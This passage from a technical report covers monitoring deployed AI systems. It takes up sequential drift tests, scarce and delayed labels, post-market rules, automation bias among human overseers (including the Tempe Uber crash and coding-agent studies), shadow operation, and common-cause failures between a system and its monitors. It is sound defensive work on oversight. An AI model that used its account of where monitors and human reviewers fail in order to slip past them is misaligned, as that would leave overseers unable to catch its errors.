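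Deliveries per hour is a useful business figure but not an SPI, because no safety claim depends on it. Because an SPI is linked to a claim, the owner also knows that after a breach someone has to repair the system or rewrite the argument. Until then, the permission to operate rests on a false statement. Kapusta and colleagues similarly want a declaration of assurance to depend on continued work to maintain it.

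### Why repeated ordinary tests mislead

Many indicators are counts that vary by chance, so choosing an alarm threshold requires statistics. This example assumes for now that the warehouse owner finds every miss. A healthy fleet averages ten misses a day, but chance produces 16 or more on about 5 per cent of days. An alarm at 16 is therefore an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level. Run daily on a healthy fleet, it gives about 18 false alarms a year, with an even chance of at least one in the first two weeks.

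The owner could raise the threshold, but it would have to be 24 misses a day to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 per cent. If the true rate then doubled to 20 a day, the test would catch it on only about 21 per cent of days, because it uses each day's count alone and doesn't combine evidence across days.

Repeating an ordinary test on all the data so far does not solve the problem either. The 5 per cent guarantee applies to one look at a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. Someone who looks every day and stops at the first bad result has many chances to get one by luck. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard confidence bound meant to be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10 per cent when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded that when they recomputed the bound as data arrived.

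### A test that stays valid however often one looks

A sequential test accumulates evidence and allows the owner to look at any time. The simplest version compares two hypotheses, here that the network misses 1 person in 1,000 or 2 in 1,000. The owner starts with a score of 1. After each encounter, the owner multiplies the score by the probability of the result under the higher rate, divided by its probability under the lower one. A miss doubles the score, because 0.002 ÷ 0.001 = 2. A detection multiplies it by 0.998 ÷ 0.999, which shrinks it by about a tenth of a per cent. After *n* encounters with *m* misses, the score, called the likelihood ratio, is

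2^*m* × (0.998 ÷ 0.999)^(*n* − *m*)

If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, the expected multiplier is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998 ÷ 0.999), which is 1. The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Under Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, a gambler who starts such a game with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in *c* chance of ever reaching £*c*. If more than one gambler in 20 reached £20 and stopped there, gamblers would hold more than £1 on average, and the game would not be fair. An alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever sounding falsely, even if the owner checks the score after every encounter for years.

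If the rate really has doubled, the score tends to grow. It is easier to follow on a logarithmic scale, in units called nats, where multiplying becomes adding. A miss adds 0.693 nats and a detection subtracts 0.0010015. At the doubled rate, the average gain per encounter is

0.002 × 0.693 − 0.998 × 0.0010015 = 0.000387 nats

or about 3.9 nats a day over 10,000 encounters. The threshold of 20 is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so the expected evidence passes it in about a day.

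This assumes that the count begins when the rate doubles. On a healthy fleet the score falls by about 3.1 nats a day, so after 30 good days it would take about 25 bad ones to recover and cross the threshold. The usual remedy is to start a new count every day and raise an alarm when any of them crosses. This weakens the guarantee, which no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm but ensures that the average wait for one is at least as many days as the threshold. With a threshold of 365, false alarms are at least a year apart on average, and the evidence needed rises to 5.9 nats, which takes about a day and a half to accumulate.

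The designer also has to choose the higher rate carefully. A test built to detect a rate of 2 in 1,000 loses evidence on average if the true rate is below about 1.44 in 1,000, so it would probably never detect a rise to 1.2 in 1,000. One solution is to average the scores of several tests, each built for a different rate. The average is still a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies to it.

### Labels limit the speed

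Staff in any warehouse will overlook some misses, so suppose they instead check 100 randomly chosen encounters a day against independent evidence and label each as a detection or a miss. If the miss rate doubles, the statistical evidence of the change grows by 0.039 nats a day, and detecting the increase takes about 78 days. By then the fleet has missed about 780 more people than it would have at the old rate.

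| New miss rate | All 10,000 encounters labelled | 1,000 a day | 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 1,000 | 16 days | 160 days | 4.4 years |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 day | 8 days | 78 days |
| 5 in 1,000 | under 1 day | under 1 day | 8 days |

These figures assume a test designed for exactly the new rate, with the threshold at 20. No test with the same 5 per cent limit can have a shorter average wait in this situation, by a theorem in sequential statistics. More labels would shorten the wait. The wait also shortens as the error rate rises, a relation that *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives for harmful shifts in general.

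Choosing better encounters to label can help as much as labelling more of them. According to the National Academies, some self-driving fleets selectively record data where the AI's decision differs from the driver's. The warehouse could similarly pick encounters where the laser scanner detects something solid but the network classifies the aisle as clear. If 100 such cases a day contained eight of the ten daily misses, a doubling of misses would raise the count from 8 to 16. The evidence would then grow by 3.1 nats a day, and the same amount of checking would detect the change in about a day. This method would not detect the change if the scanner also missed the people involved in the extra misses, so some randomly chosen encounters still need to be labelled.

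### From raw errors to the cause of a change

The owner rarely knows the old error rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore compute an upper bound on the error before release and a lower bound on the error in use, updating the lower bound as labels arrive. Their method raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and one version allows the inputs to keep drifting. In simulations, they used 1,000 examples to set the first bound and treated a five-point fall in accuracy as significant.

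That is too coarse for the warehouse. An owner whose release test had one miss in 1,000 encounters could be 95 per cent sure only that the true rate was below about 4.7 in 1,000, so the uncertainty in the starting figure would hide a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000. The release test therefore has to be large enough to provide a baseline as well as to justify approval.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) detect changes faster and try to identify their cause. Their method ranks the model's error on each new case against its errors on a reference set. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a program that bets on the next rank cannot expect to make money. Growing winnings are therefore evidence of change, and Ville's inequality sets the same limit on false alarms. A plain version also reacts to harmless shifts, so WATCH gives more weight to reference cases that resemble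 the new inputs. A parallel test looks at the inputs alone. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weighting to correct. If only the main test does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

With a 1 per cent limit on false alarms, WATCH detected a harmful change in medical-expenditure data after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. On two other datasets it was three to five times as fast. The comparison used abrupt artificial changes. WATCH also needs the correct answer for every case, which the warehouse does not have. The researchers have corrected their theory, which lacked a necessary assumption in earlier versions of the paper, and report that the correction does not affect the experiments.

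Mortgage lenders are better placed, because they learn every month which borrowers have repaid early. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, uses this information to separate a change in the number of early repayments from a change in how well a model's scores predict which loans will be repaid early. The number changes whenever interest rates fall, and the model may then need only an adjustment to its overall level. To check the scores, the method takes each month's count as given and tests only whether they explain which loans were repaid. On US mortgages from January 2016, the level test crossed its threshold of 20 after two years, both for a model retrained every January and for one frozen in 2015. The test for a serious weakening of the scores never crossed its threshold for either model. A more sensitive rule, which looked for any change in how well the scores predicted early repayment,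 signaled a decline in the frozen model in April 2018. Whether a model is judged to have deteriorated therefore depends partly on how small a change matters to its owner.

### Few, late and biased labels

If labels are scarce, another model can supply provisional ones. Suppose a larger model checks the network's answers on 10,000 warehouse pictures and flags 3.0 per cent as wrong. People then label 500 of the pictures and find errors on 2.2 per cent, while the larger model flags 3.2 per cent of the same pictures. The larger model overstates the error rate by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 2.0 per cent. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) build this correction into a sequential test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The test's limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the larger model is, although a poor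 one saves little time.

The combined method was modestly faster than true labels alone. In an image test with one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures per step, the error exceeded its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone, and a method with no true labels never raised one. With a language model answering questions, the combined method took about 220 steps to react, compared with 250 for true labels alone. The limit on false alarms was also loose, at 25 per cent in total by default. The results are better evidence for collecting at least a few true labels than for replacing them.

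Methods that use no labels often estimate a model's performance from its own confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that a widely used open-source tool of this kind, from the company NannyML, typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and answers changes. If a network remains 98 per cent confident after such a change, the estimate will still be two errors per 100 answers, however many the network actually makes.

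When labels arrive late, the owner cannot use them to detect deterioration in the meantime. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a check on true outcomes fired soon after the classifier began to fail if labels were immediate, but with realistic delays of months to years it never fired before the simulation ended. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sequential test keeps its guarantee despite delayed labels if the tester processes them in order of arrival and the delay does not depend on the outcome. The last condition could easily fail in the warehouse. Workers report a frightening near miss the same afternoon, while routine encounters wait weeks for review, so the newest labels would always make the network look worse than it is.

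Delayed outcomes can also distort a comparison between two versions. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) points out that a treatment may change which outcomes have arrived by a given date. If a new version of the network makes vehicles stop harder, staff may report its failures sooner, which would make it look worse than the old version for the first few weeks.

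Sometimes a system's own decisions determine which labels arrive. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that this invalidates a simple error rate computed from the available labels. The warehouse's triggered clips have the same bias. Random checks avoid it only if the network's output doesn't influence which encounters staff check.

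### Post-market monitoring in practice

Regulators increasingly expect suppliers to look for deterioration, but have not settled how they should do it. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document and run a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse performance data, from users or other sources, throughout the AI system's life, and use it to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. Like the logging duties, Article 72 will have little practical effect until the Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

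The article sets no sample size, error rate or maximum delay. A plan to label 100 random encounters a day might well satisfy it, but would take 78 days to detect a doubled miss rate. A supplier can make its plan more useful by stating the smallest deterioration that matters, how soon the monitoring must detect it and how many labels that requires.

In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they monitor AI devices in use. It noted that developers mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. The agency asked which metrics people use, what triggers a closer evaluation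 and how they combine expert review with automated checks. It wanted methods already working at scale in clinics. The request proposed no rules, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may need to monitor both their own software and the foundation model, the general-purpose model underlying the device. This would be difficult for a manufacturer that only rents the model.

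Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA may accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That could be reasonable for a device whose mistakes a doctor discovers within hours. It would be a poor choice for one that predicts whether a cancer will return, because it takes years to find out whether the predictions were correct, and patients would bear the risk in the meantime.

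The paper is not guidance, and no one has to follow it. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. Until that guidance appears, manufacturers must choose and defend their own thresholds for drift.

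## People as observers

Drift tests need people to supply correct answers, and many monitors need someone to act on their warnings. A person can observe an AI system by watching it live with the power to intervene, by reviewing a sample of its records afterwards, or by investigating an incident. A live watcher may have only a second to respond after days without a problem. A reviewer can pause and replay a clip, and an investigator can spend months on one event. People tend to do badly at live watching, for reasons that matter less in review and investigation.

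### Watching for a rare failure

Suppose the warehouse's owner hires someone to watch one vehicle's camera feed and press a stop button whenever the network misses a person. The vehicle meets 200 people a day and misses one every five days, so the watcher sees 999 correct detections for every miss. If a worker steps out 3 metres ahead of a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second, and the vehicle needs 1.4 metres to stop after the watcher presses the button, the watcher has 0.8 seconds to realise that it is not slowing down and react. Someone watching four vehicles would have more misses to catch but would usually be looking at another screen when one happened.

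### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and Uber paid an operator to sit in the driver's seat and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car, the operator and the company each did.

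The driving system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres and expected the operator to deal with real hazards. The system did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact.

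The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start a response that prevented the crash.

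Uber had a camera pointing at the operator in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. If she behaved on other trips as she did on this one, a supervisor who checked ten random moments in her recordings would have had a 98 per cent chance of seeing her look down at least once.

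Uber had also removed two backups. Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in each car to take notes and could warn the driver. Uber then simplified note-taking with a tablet and cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. The other backup was the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

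Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo, but when the British centre Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot. Before testing resumed in December 2018, Uber fixed the conflict between the systems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority. It also restored the second operator and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

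The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the company's poor supervision as a contributing one. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, blames the design more directly, because Uber chose not to alert the operator when the software struggled to identify an object and included no way to detect distraction. Her account is more useful to a designer because, according to the research the NTSB reviewed, people detect fewer failures when a system seldom fails, so operators' attention will probably get worse as the software gets better. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have caused little disruption, although an alert at every change of classification might have sounded far too often.

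### Accepting wrong answers

The Tempe operator missed a hazard that the system had not flagged in time, which psychologists call an error of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, attributes both to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output.

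Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with a current kind of AI system, a coding agent. Each of 36 people used the agent to write code for six small programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had an error that the checks did not catch. The instructions explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. The study had usable results for 71 cases in which the checks did not catch the error. Participants left the error unresolved in 43 of these cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

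Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the hidden errors and beginners 17 per cent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven tasks from six people are too few to establish how fast attention fades. Still, a watcher in the warehouse would see about a thousand correct detections between misses, and could relax during that time.

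Professional developers take similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found developers treating test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct.

Medical experts can also follow bad advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The researchers had invented the product, so these results may not apply to a working tool in a clinic.

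A well-designed warning can reduce automation bias. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped, and the traffic light would not help with an error that all the models shared.

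*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's output. The lack of incentive probably explains part of the effect, but the Tempe operator was a trained employee doing her own job.

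The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if the correction took extra work. A designer can act on this with little effort by making it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it.

### Reviewing a random sample

A reviewer working from recordings does not have to react in time, and can measure how often the system fails. If the network misses a proportion *p* of people, the chance that *n* randomly chosen encounters contain no miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, this chance is just under 5 per cent. So if reviewers check 3,000 random encounters and find no miss, they can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 30 seconds per encounter, the review takes 25 hours.

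| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed, with no miss | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours |

The warehouse fleet would usually fail this test, because it misses 1 person in 1,000. Reviewers would expect to find about three misses in 3,000 encounters, and if they found exactly three, they could conclude only that the rate was below about 2.6 in 1,000. To have a good chance of a sample with no misses, the network's true miss rate must be far below the limit the owner wants to prove. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of no misses is 74 per cent.

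The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every miss on the recording. If they overlook one in five, finding no misses in 3,000 encounters rules out only rates above 1.25 in 1,000. The result is also an average across all encounters, so the miss rate could be higher for some types. If one encounter in twenty involves a padded coat, the sample contains about 150 of them, and finding no misses among those shows only that the miss rate for coats is below about 1 in 50.

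Finding the encounters can take longer than judging them. Reviewers cannot use the network's list of detections, because it leaves out everyone the network missed. The fleet meets people 10,000 times in 1,000 vehicle-hours, so about one in twelve random 30-second clips contains an encounter, and reviewers would have to watch 300 hours of clips to see 3,000 encounters. They can shorten the search by using the laser scanner to list moments when something solid was close to the vehicle, but they must also watch some random clips to look for people the scanner missed.

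Failures are far more common among the cases that a monitor has flagged, so reviewing those cases is a good way to find examples for retraining. But they aren't enough to estimate the miss rate for the fleet. Suppose the warehouse's error monitor flags 100 encounters on a winter day, and a reviewer who checks them all finds 15 misses. The reviewer would get the same result whether the other 9,900 encounters contained four misses or forty. To estimate the rate, the owner must also review a random sample of the unflagged encounters.

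### Judging before seeing the system's answer

A reviewer who watches the cardboard clip with the words "aisle clear" on the screen may repeat the network's mistake. Reviewers should therefore watch the original video without the network's labels and record whether anyone was in the vehicle's path before they see what the network reported. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

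When the two answers differ, a second person should decide between them without knowing which came from the network. If the owner is comparing two versions of the network, reviewers also should not know which version produced a clip, because they may expect the newer one to be better.

Keeping the first judgement also lets the owner measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a measure of how often a person who was right at first changes to the system's wrong answer. If reviewers often do this, the owner should use only their first answers to estimate the miss rate.

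Blind review of the dispatcher's work is harder, because the reviewer has to judge a route and not just look for a person. A manager could plan a route from the same request and map before seeing the agent's, which might take five minutes per case. For longer work, such as rerouting the whole fleet, the manager can write down what a good plan must do before seeing the agent's plan, for example never put two vehicles in the narrow aisle at once. A fluent explanation is then less likely to change the manager's standard, though the agent still has some influence.

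### Investigating an incident

An investigator starts from a known failure and tries to find its cause. The Tempe investigation is a good model because the NTSB did not rely on a single record. The operator said that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input at that time, the video showed her looking towards the bottom of the console, and the streaming service's records showed a programme playing.

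The video from the car's front cameras could have misled anyone who relied on it alone. The woman is visible only in the last two seconds, so it looks as if no driver could have stopped. Investigators returned to the road at the same time of night and found that visibility was much better than it appeared in the video. A police officer driving the same car could see a person in dark clothing from 194 metres away.

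The NTSB also considered whether an attentive driver, the factory braking system or better supervision would have prevented the death. It does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. A company can copy part of this approach by separating safety investigations from discipline, which gives staff less reason to hide what they did.

In the warehouse, an investigator would interview the man with the cardboard, replay the original pictures through the network, and check whether the laser scanner had detected him and, if so, why it did not stop the vehicle. The investigator should also ask other workers about similar near misses they never reported. An investigation can expose a dangerous design after a single event, which a sample of 3,000 encounters might easily miss. But it takes time (the NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash) and cannot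 show how common the failure is.

### Graded autonomy

Porter and colleagues propose releasing a system in stages, the way hospitals train medical residents, with both live supervision and later review. They intend this for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly, such as a robot neurosurgeon that would diagnose patients, plan operations and carry them out.

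Under graded autonomy, developers train the system for all its tasks, but testers certify only the least risky task that is useful by itself. Evaluators then judge the system's records of what it would have done on riskier tasks. If those choices are good enough, the owner allows the next task under close supervision, and relaxes supervision as evidence builds up.

Porter and colleagues apply this to an autonomous fighter aircraft. The military would first clear it only for reconnaissance, during which it would record when it would have used electronic attack. If evaluators approved of those choices, the aircraft could carry out such attacks, but only if a person authorised each one. Its software can stay the same throughout, without any learning, while evaluators gather more evidence about it.

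Recording choices that a system does not carry out is often called shadow operation. It can expose plainly bad choices at no risk. Suppose a warehouse vehicle limited to 1 metre a second records that it would have chosen 2 metres a second with a worker standing 1.5 metres ahead. At 2 metres a second it needs 1.7 metres to stop safely, so evaluators can reject the choice.

They cannot approve the good choices with the same confidence, because the system never carries these choices out and no one sees their effects. Two seconds after choosing the higher speed, the vehicle would have been 2 metres further along the aisle, with a different view. The worker might have jumped back, frozen or stepped into its path. The recording shows only what the vehicle's sensors recorded at low speed and how people behaved around it. Each shadow choice is therefore evidence about one decision in a situation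 that the system's cautious behaviour produced, and even a thousand of them do not show that the vehicle can handle the consequences of its own choices. In the same way, a resident's good plan for an operation does not show that he could stop the bleeding if he cut an artery.

A simulation can extend the recording by a few seconds, but only by assuming how the worker would react. Eventually someone has to let the vehicle drive faster, first around a dummy and then around people who know about the trial. A supervisor with a stop button would be a weak safeguard at that stage, since 0.8 seconds is very little time. Porter and colleagues accept that a human safety net works only for tasks that people can meaningfully oversee, so this trial also needs the automatic distance check.

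### When a person is only a formality

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes what people can contribute when they oversee AI agents, including knowledge of the context, preferences and the ability to deal with unexpected events. A warehouse supervisor may know things that no sensor reports, such as that a school group is visiting this afternoon or that the worker who usually guides vehicles past the loading bay is off sick. People also have to make decisions that are not about accuracy, such as how many extra stops are worth accepting to avoid one near miss.

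This knowledge only helps if the person has time to apply it. If the owner requires a manager to approve all 5,000 of the dispatcher's daily steps, the manager has to approve one every 14 seconds over a 20-hour day. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who resolved a hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Some of the difference must be the time it took to fix the error, but even those who did not resolve it took far longer than 14 seconds. If the manager approves only the 20 steps a day that are hardest to reverse, they have an average of an hour for each.

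The manager also needs evidence that is easier to check than the original problem is to solve. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when people can easily verify the answer. A current photograph of the aisle would let the manager confirm in seconds that it is open, while a well-written paragraph on the route's efficiency would not show this and might make a bad route more convincing.

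An owner cannot tell from the approvals alone whether anyone is checking. A manager who has approved 1,000 commands in a row may have a very good dispatcher or may have stopped reading. Asking how confident the manager feels is little help, because people were also confident about code with hidden errors. Eye movements and heart measurements gave no reliable sign of good oversight in the experiment either. Records of how long the manager takes and whether they open the photograph before approving are more informative. The owner should also ask what happens after a refusal. If the manager has to explain every late delivery to a superior but never has to explain an approval, the approval step does more to give the company a record of approvals than to protect its workers.

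Sometimes a person can do more by acting before the system does. The developers in Dhanorkar's study also set limits on their agents in advance and planned the work with them. A manager who spends ten minutes each morning closing the aisles where people will be working gives the dispatcher fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake that the manager would have only 0.8 seconds to catch.

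## Technical independence and shared causes of failure

In a warehouse, a software monitor, a laser scanner and a human reviewer will each catch most of what the others miss only if they fail in different cases. An observer is technically independent of a system if the two share no sensors, data, code, models or assumptions that could make them fail together. Separate staff and budgets do not guarantee this, because two rival companies can make the same mistake.

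### What a system and its observer can share

A common cause is one fault or condition that makes two supposedly separate parts fail at once. The table gives a hypothetical warehouse example for each thing a system and its monitor might share.

| What they share | How both fail |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Dust on the lens blurs the only picture that either of them receives. |
| Power | A loose battery connector switches both off. |
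| Processor | The chip overheats and slows down, so the detection and the monitor's warning both come too late. |
| Clock | The clock runs fast, so both underestimate the vehicle's speed and its stopping distance. |
| Training data | The training pictures contain no padded winter coats, so both overlook people who wear them. |
| Base model | The dispatcher and the model that checks it are versions of one language model, and both take "closed except for deliveries" to mean "open". |
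| Specification | It describes people as upright, so neither has to detect a worker kneeling beside a pallet. |
| Assumption about the world | Both assume a dry floor, so both leave too little room to stop on a wet one. |

Engineers can find shared hardware by tracing wires and reading circuit diagrams. Shared assumptions are harder to find because nobody may have written them down. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that engineers have many tools for identifying shared mechanisms but much less expertise with assumptions. For example, designers often assume that computers fed by the same signal will all read the same value, but a signal slightly outside its specified range may count as "on" for one and "off" for another.

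Software that prepares data for the system is also easy to overlook. A program in the warehouse vehicle might crop and brighten each picture before the network receives it. If the monitor uses the same prepared pictures and the program crops too much from the left edge, a person standing there will be missing from both inputs. Fenn and colleagues warn against giving a monitor the same prepared data. The shared software would have to meet the monitor's higher standard, which removes much of the benefit of a separate monitor.

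### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that the two units had identical hardware and software, and that both stopped working at almost the same moment. The standby unit stopped first, so the rocket had no backup when the active unit stopped.

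The software in each unit had tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format too small to hold it. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and partly because they believed the other three could never grow too large. That belief was wrong for the new rocket's flight path.

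The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. It aligned the unit before launch, and on earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for a short time so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers had kept the software because it worked well on Ariane 4.

The Board said the decision to shut down the processor came from a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A second unit protects well against those. If each unit independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking during a flight, the chance of losing both would be one in a million. But an identical second unit gives no protection when the flight path triggers a software error, because it will make the same error. The Board described the result as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

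Neither the design of the units nor their tests accounted for the Ariane 5 flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

### Different functions and different developers

ARP4754, a guideline from the standards body SAE International for developing civil aircraft systems, distinguishes independence of function from independence of development. Two parts have independence of function if they do different jobs under different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to defeat both. For example, an aircraft can slow on the runway with its wheel brakes or by reversing its engines' thrust. Two parts have independence of development if different people, tools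 or programming languages produce them, so that one design or coding mistake is unlikely to appear in both. Two brake controllers that separate teams program from the same requirements have only independence of development.

Ariane 5's reference units had neither separately written software nor different methods of estimating the rocket's orientation. A second team writing its own software might have protected the conversion that failed, but it would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the flight path. A backup that estimated orientation by another method would have been more likely to survive.

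Regulators give credit for independence. According to Fenn and colleagues, the 2010 revision of ARP4754 lets a designer develop a main function to level A and its backup only to level C, if the two are sufficiently independent. The designer can make this reduction only once per design, because otherwise several layers could each meet a lower standard by relying on the others.

An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows why duplicating a function may not be enough. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was meant to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one that counted as healthier could not send them. A separate backup should have warned the crew of low fuel, but the display ignored its warning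 unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

A monitor that checked each computer against its own software requirements would not have detected this problem, because the requirements were wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend taking a monitor's rules from the system's safety case. For the A340, such a rule might set a minimum fuel level in each tank that feeds an engine. In the warehouse, a monitor that checks the distance to any solid object is more functionally independent than a second detector of people, even one from another supplier.

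### Why separately built parts fail together

Two parts can fail together even without a shared component, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose the warehouse's monitor is a second network that looks for people the detector missed. On average, the detector misses 0.1 per cent of people and the monitor misses 5 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss one person in 20,000 (0.1 per cent × 5 per cent). With 10,000 encounters a day, that is an average of 0.5 unnoticed misses a day.

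In another case, 95 per cent of the encounters are easy and 5 per cent are hard because people are partly hidden or in deep shadow. The averages stay the same, but the misses are concentrated in the hard group.

| Encounters | Number a day | Detector's miss rate | Monitor's miss rate | Missed by detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,500 | 0.02% | 1% | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Hard | 500 | 1.62% | 81% | 8.1 | 6.56 |
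| All | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 10 | 6.58 |

About 6.6 misses a day actually go unnoticed, 13 times the prediction. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the detector's misses in easy encounters, but the detector makes fewer than two such misses a day.
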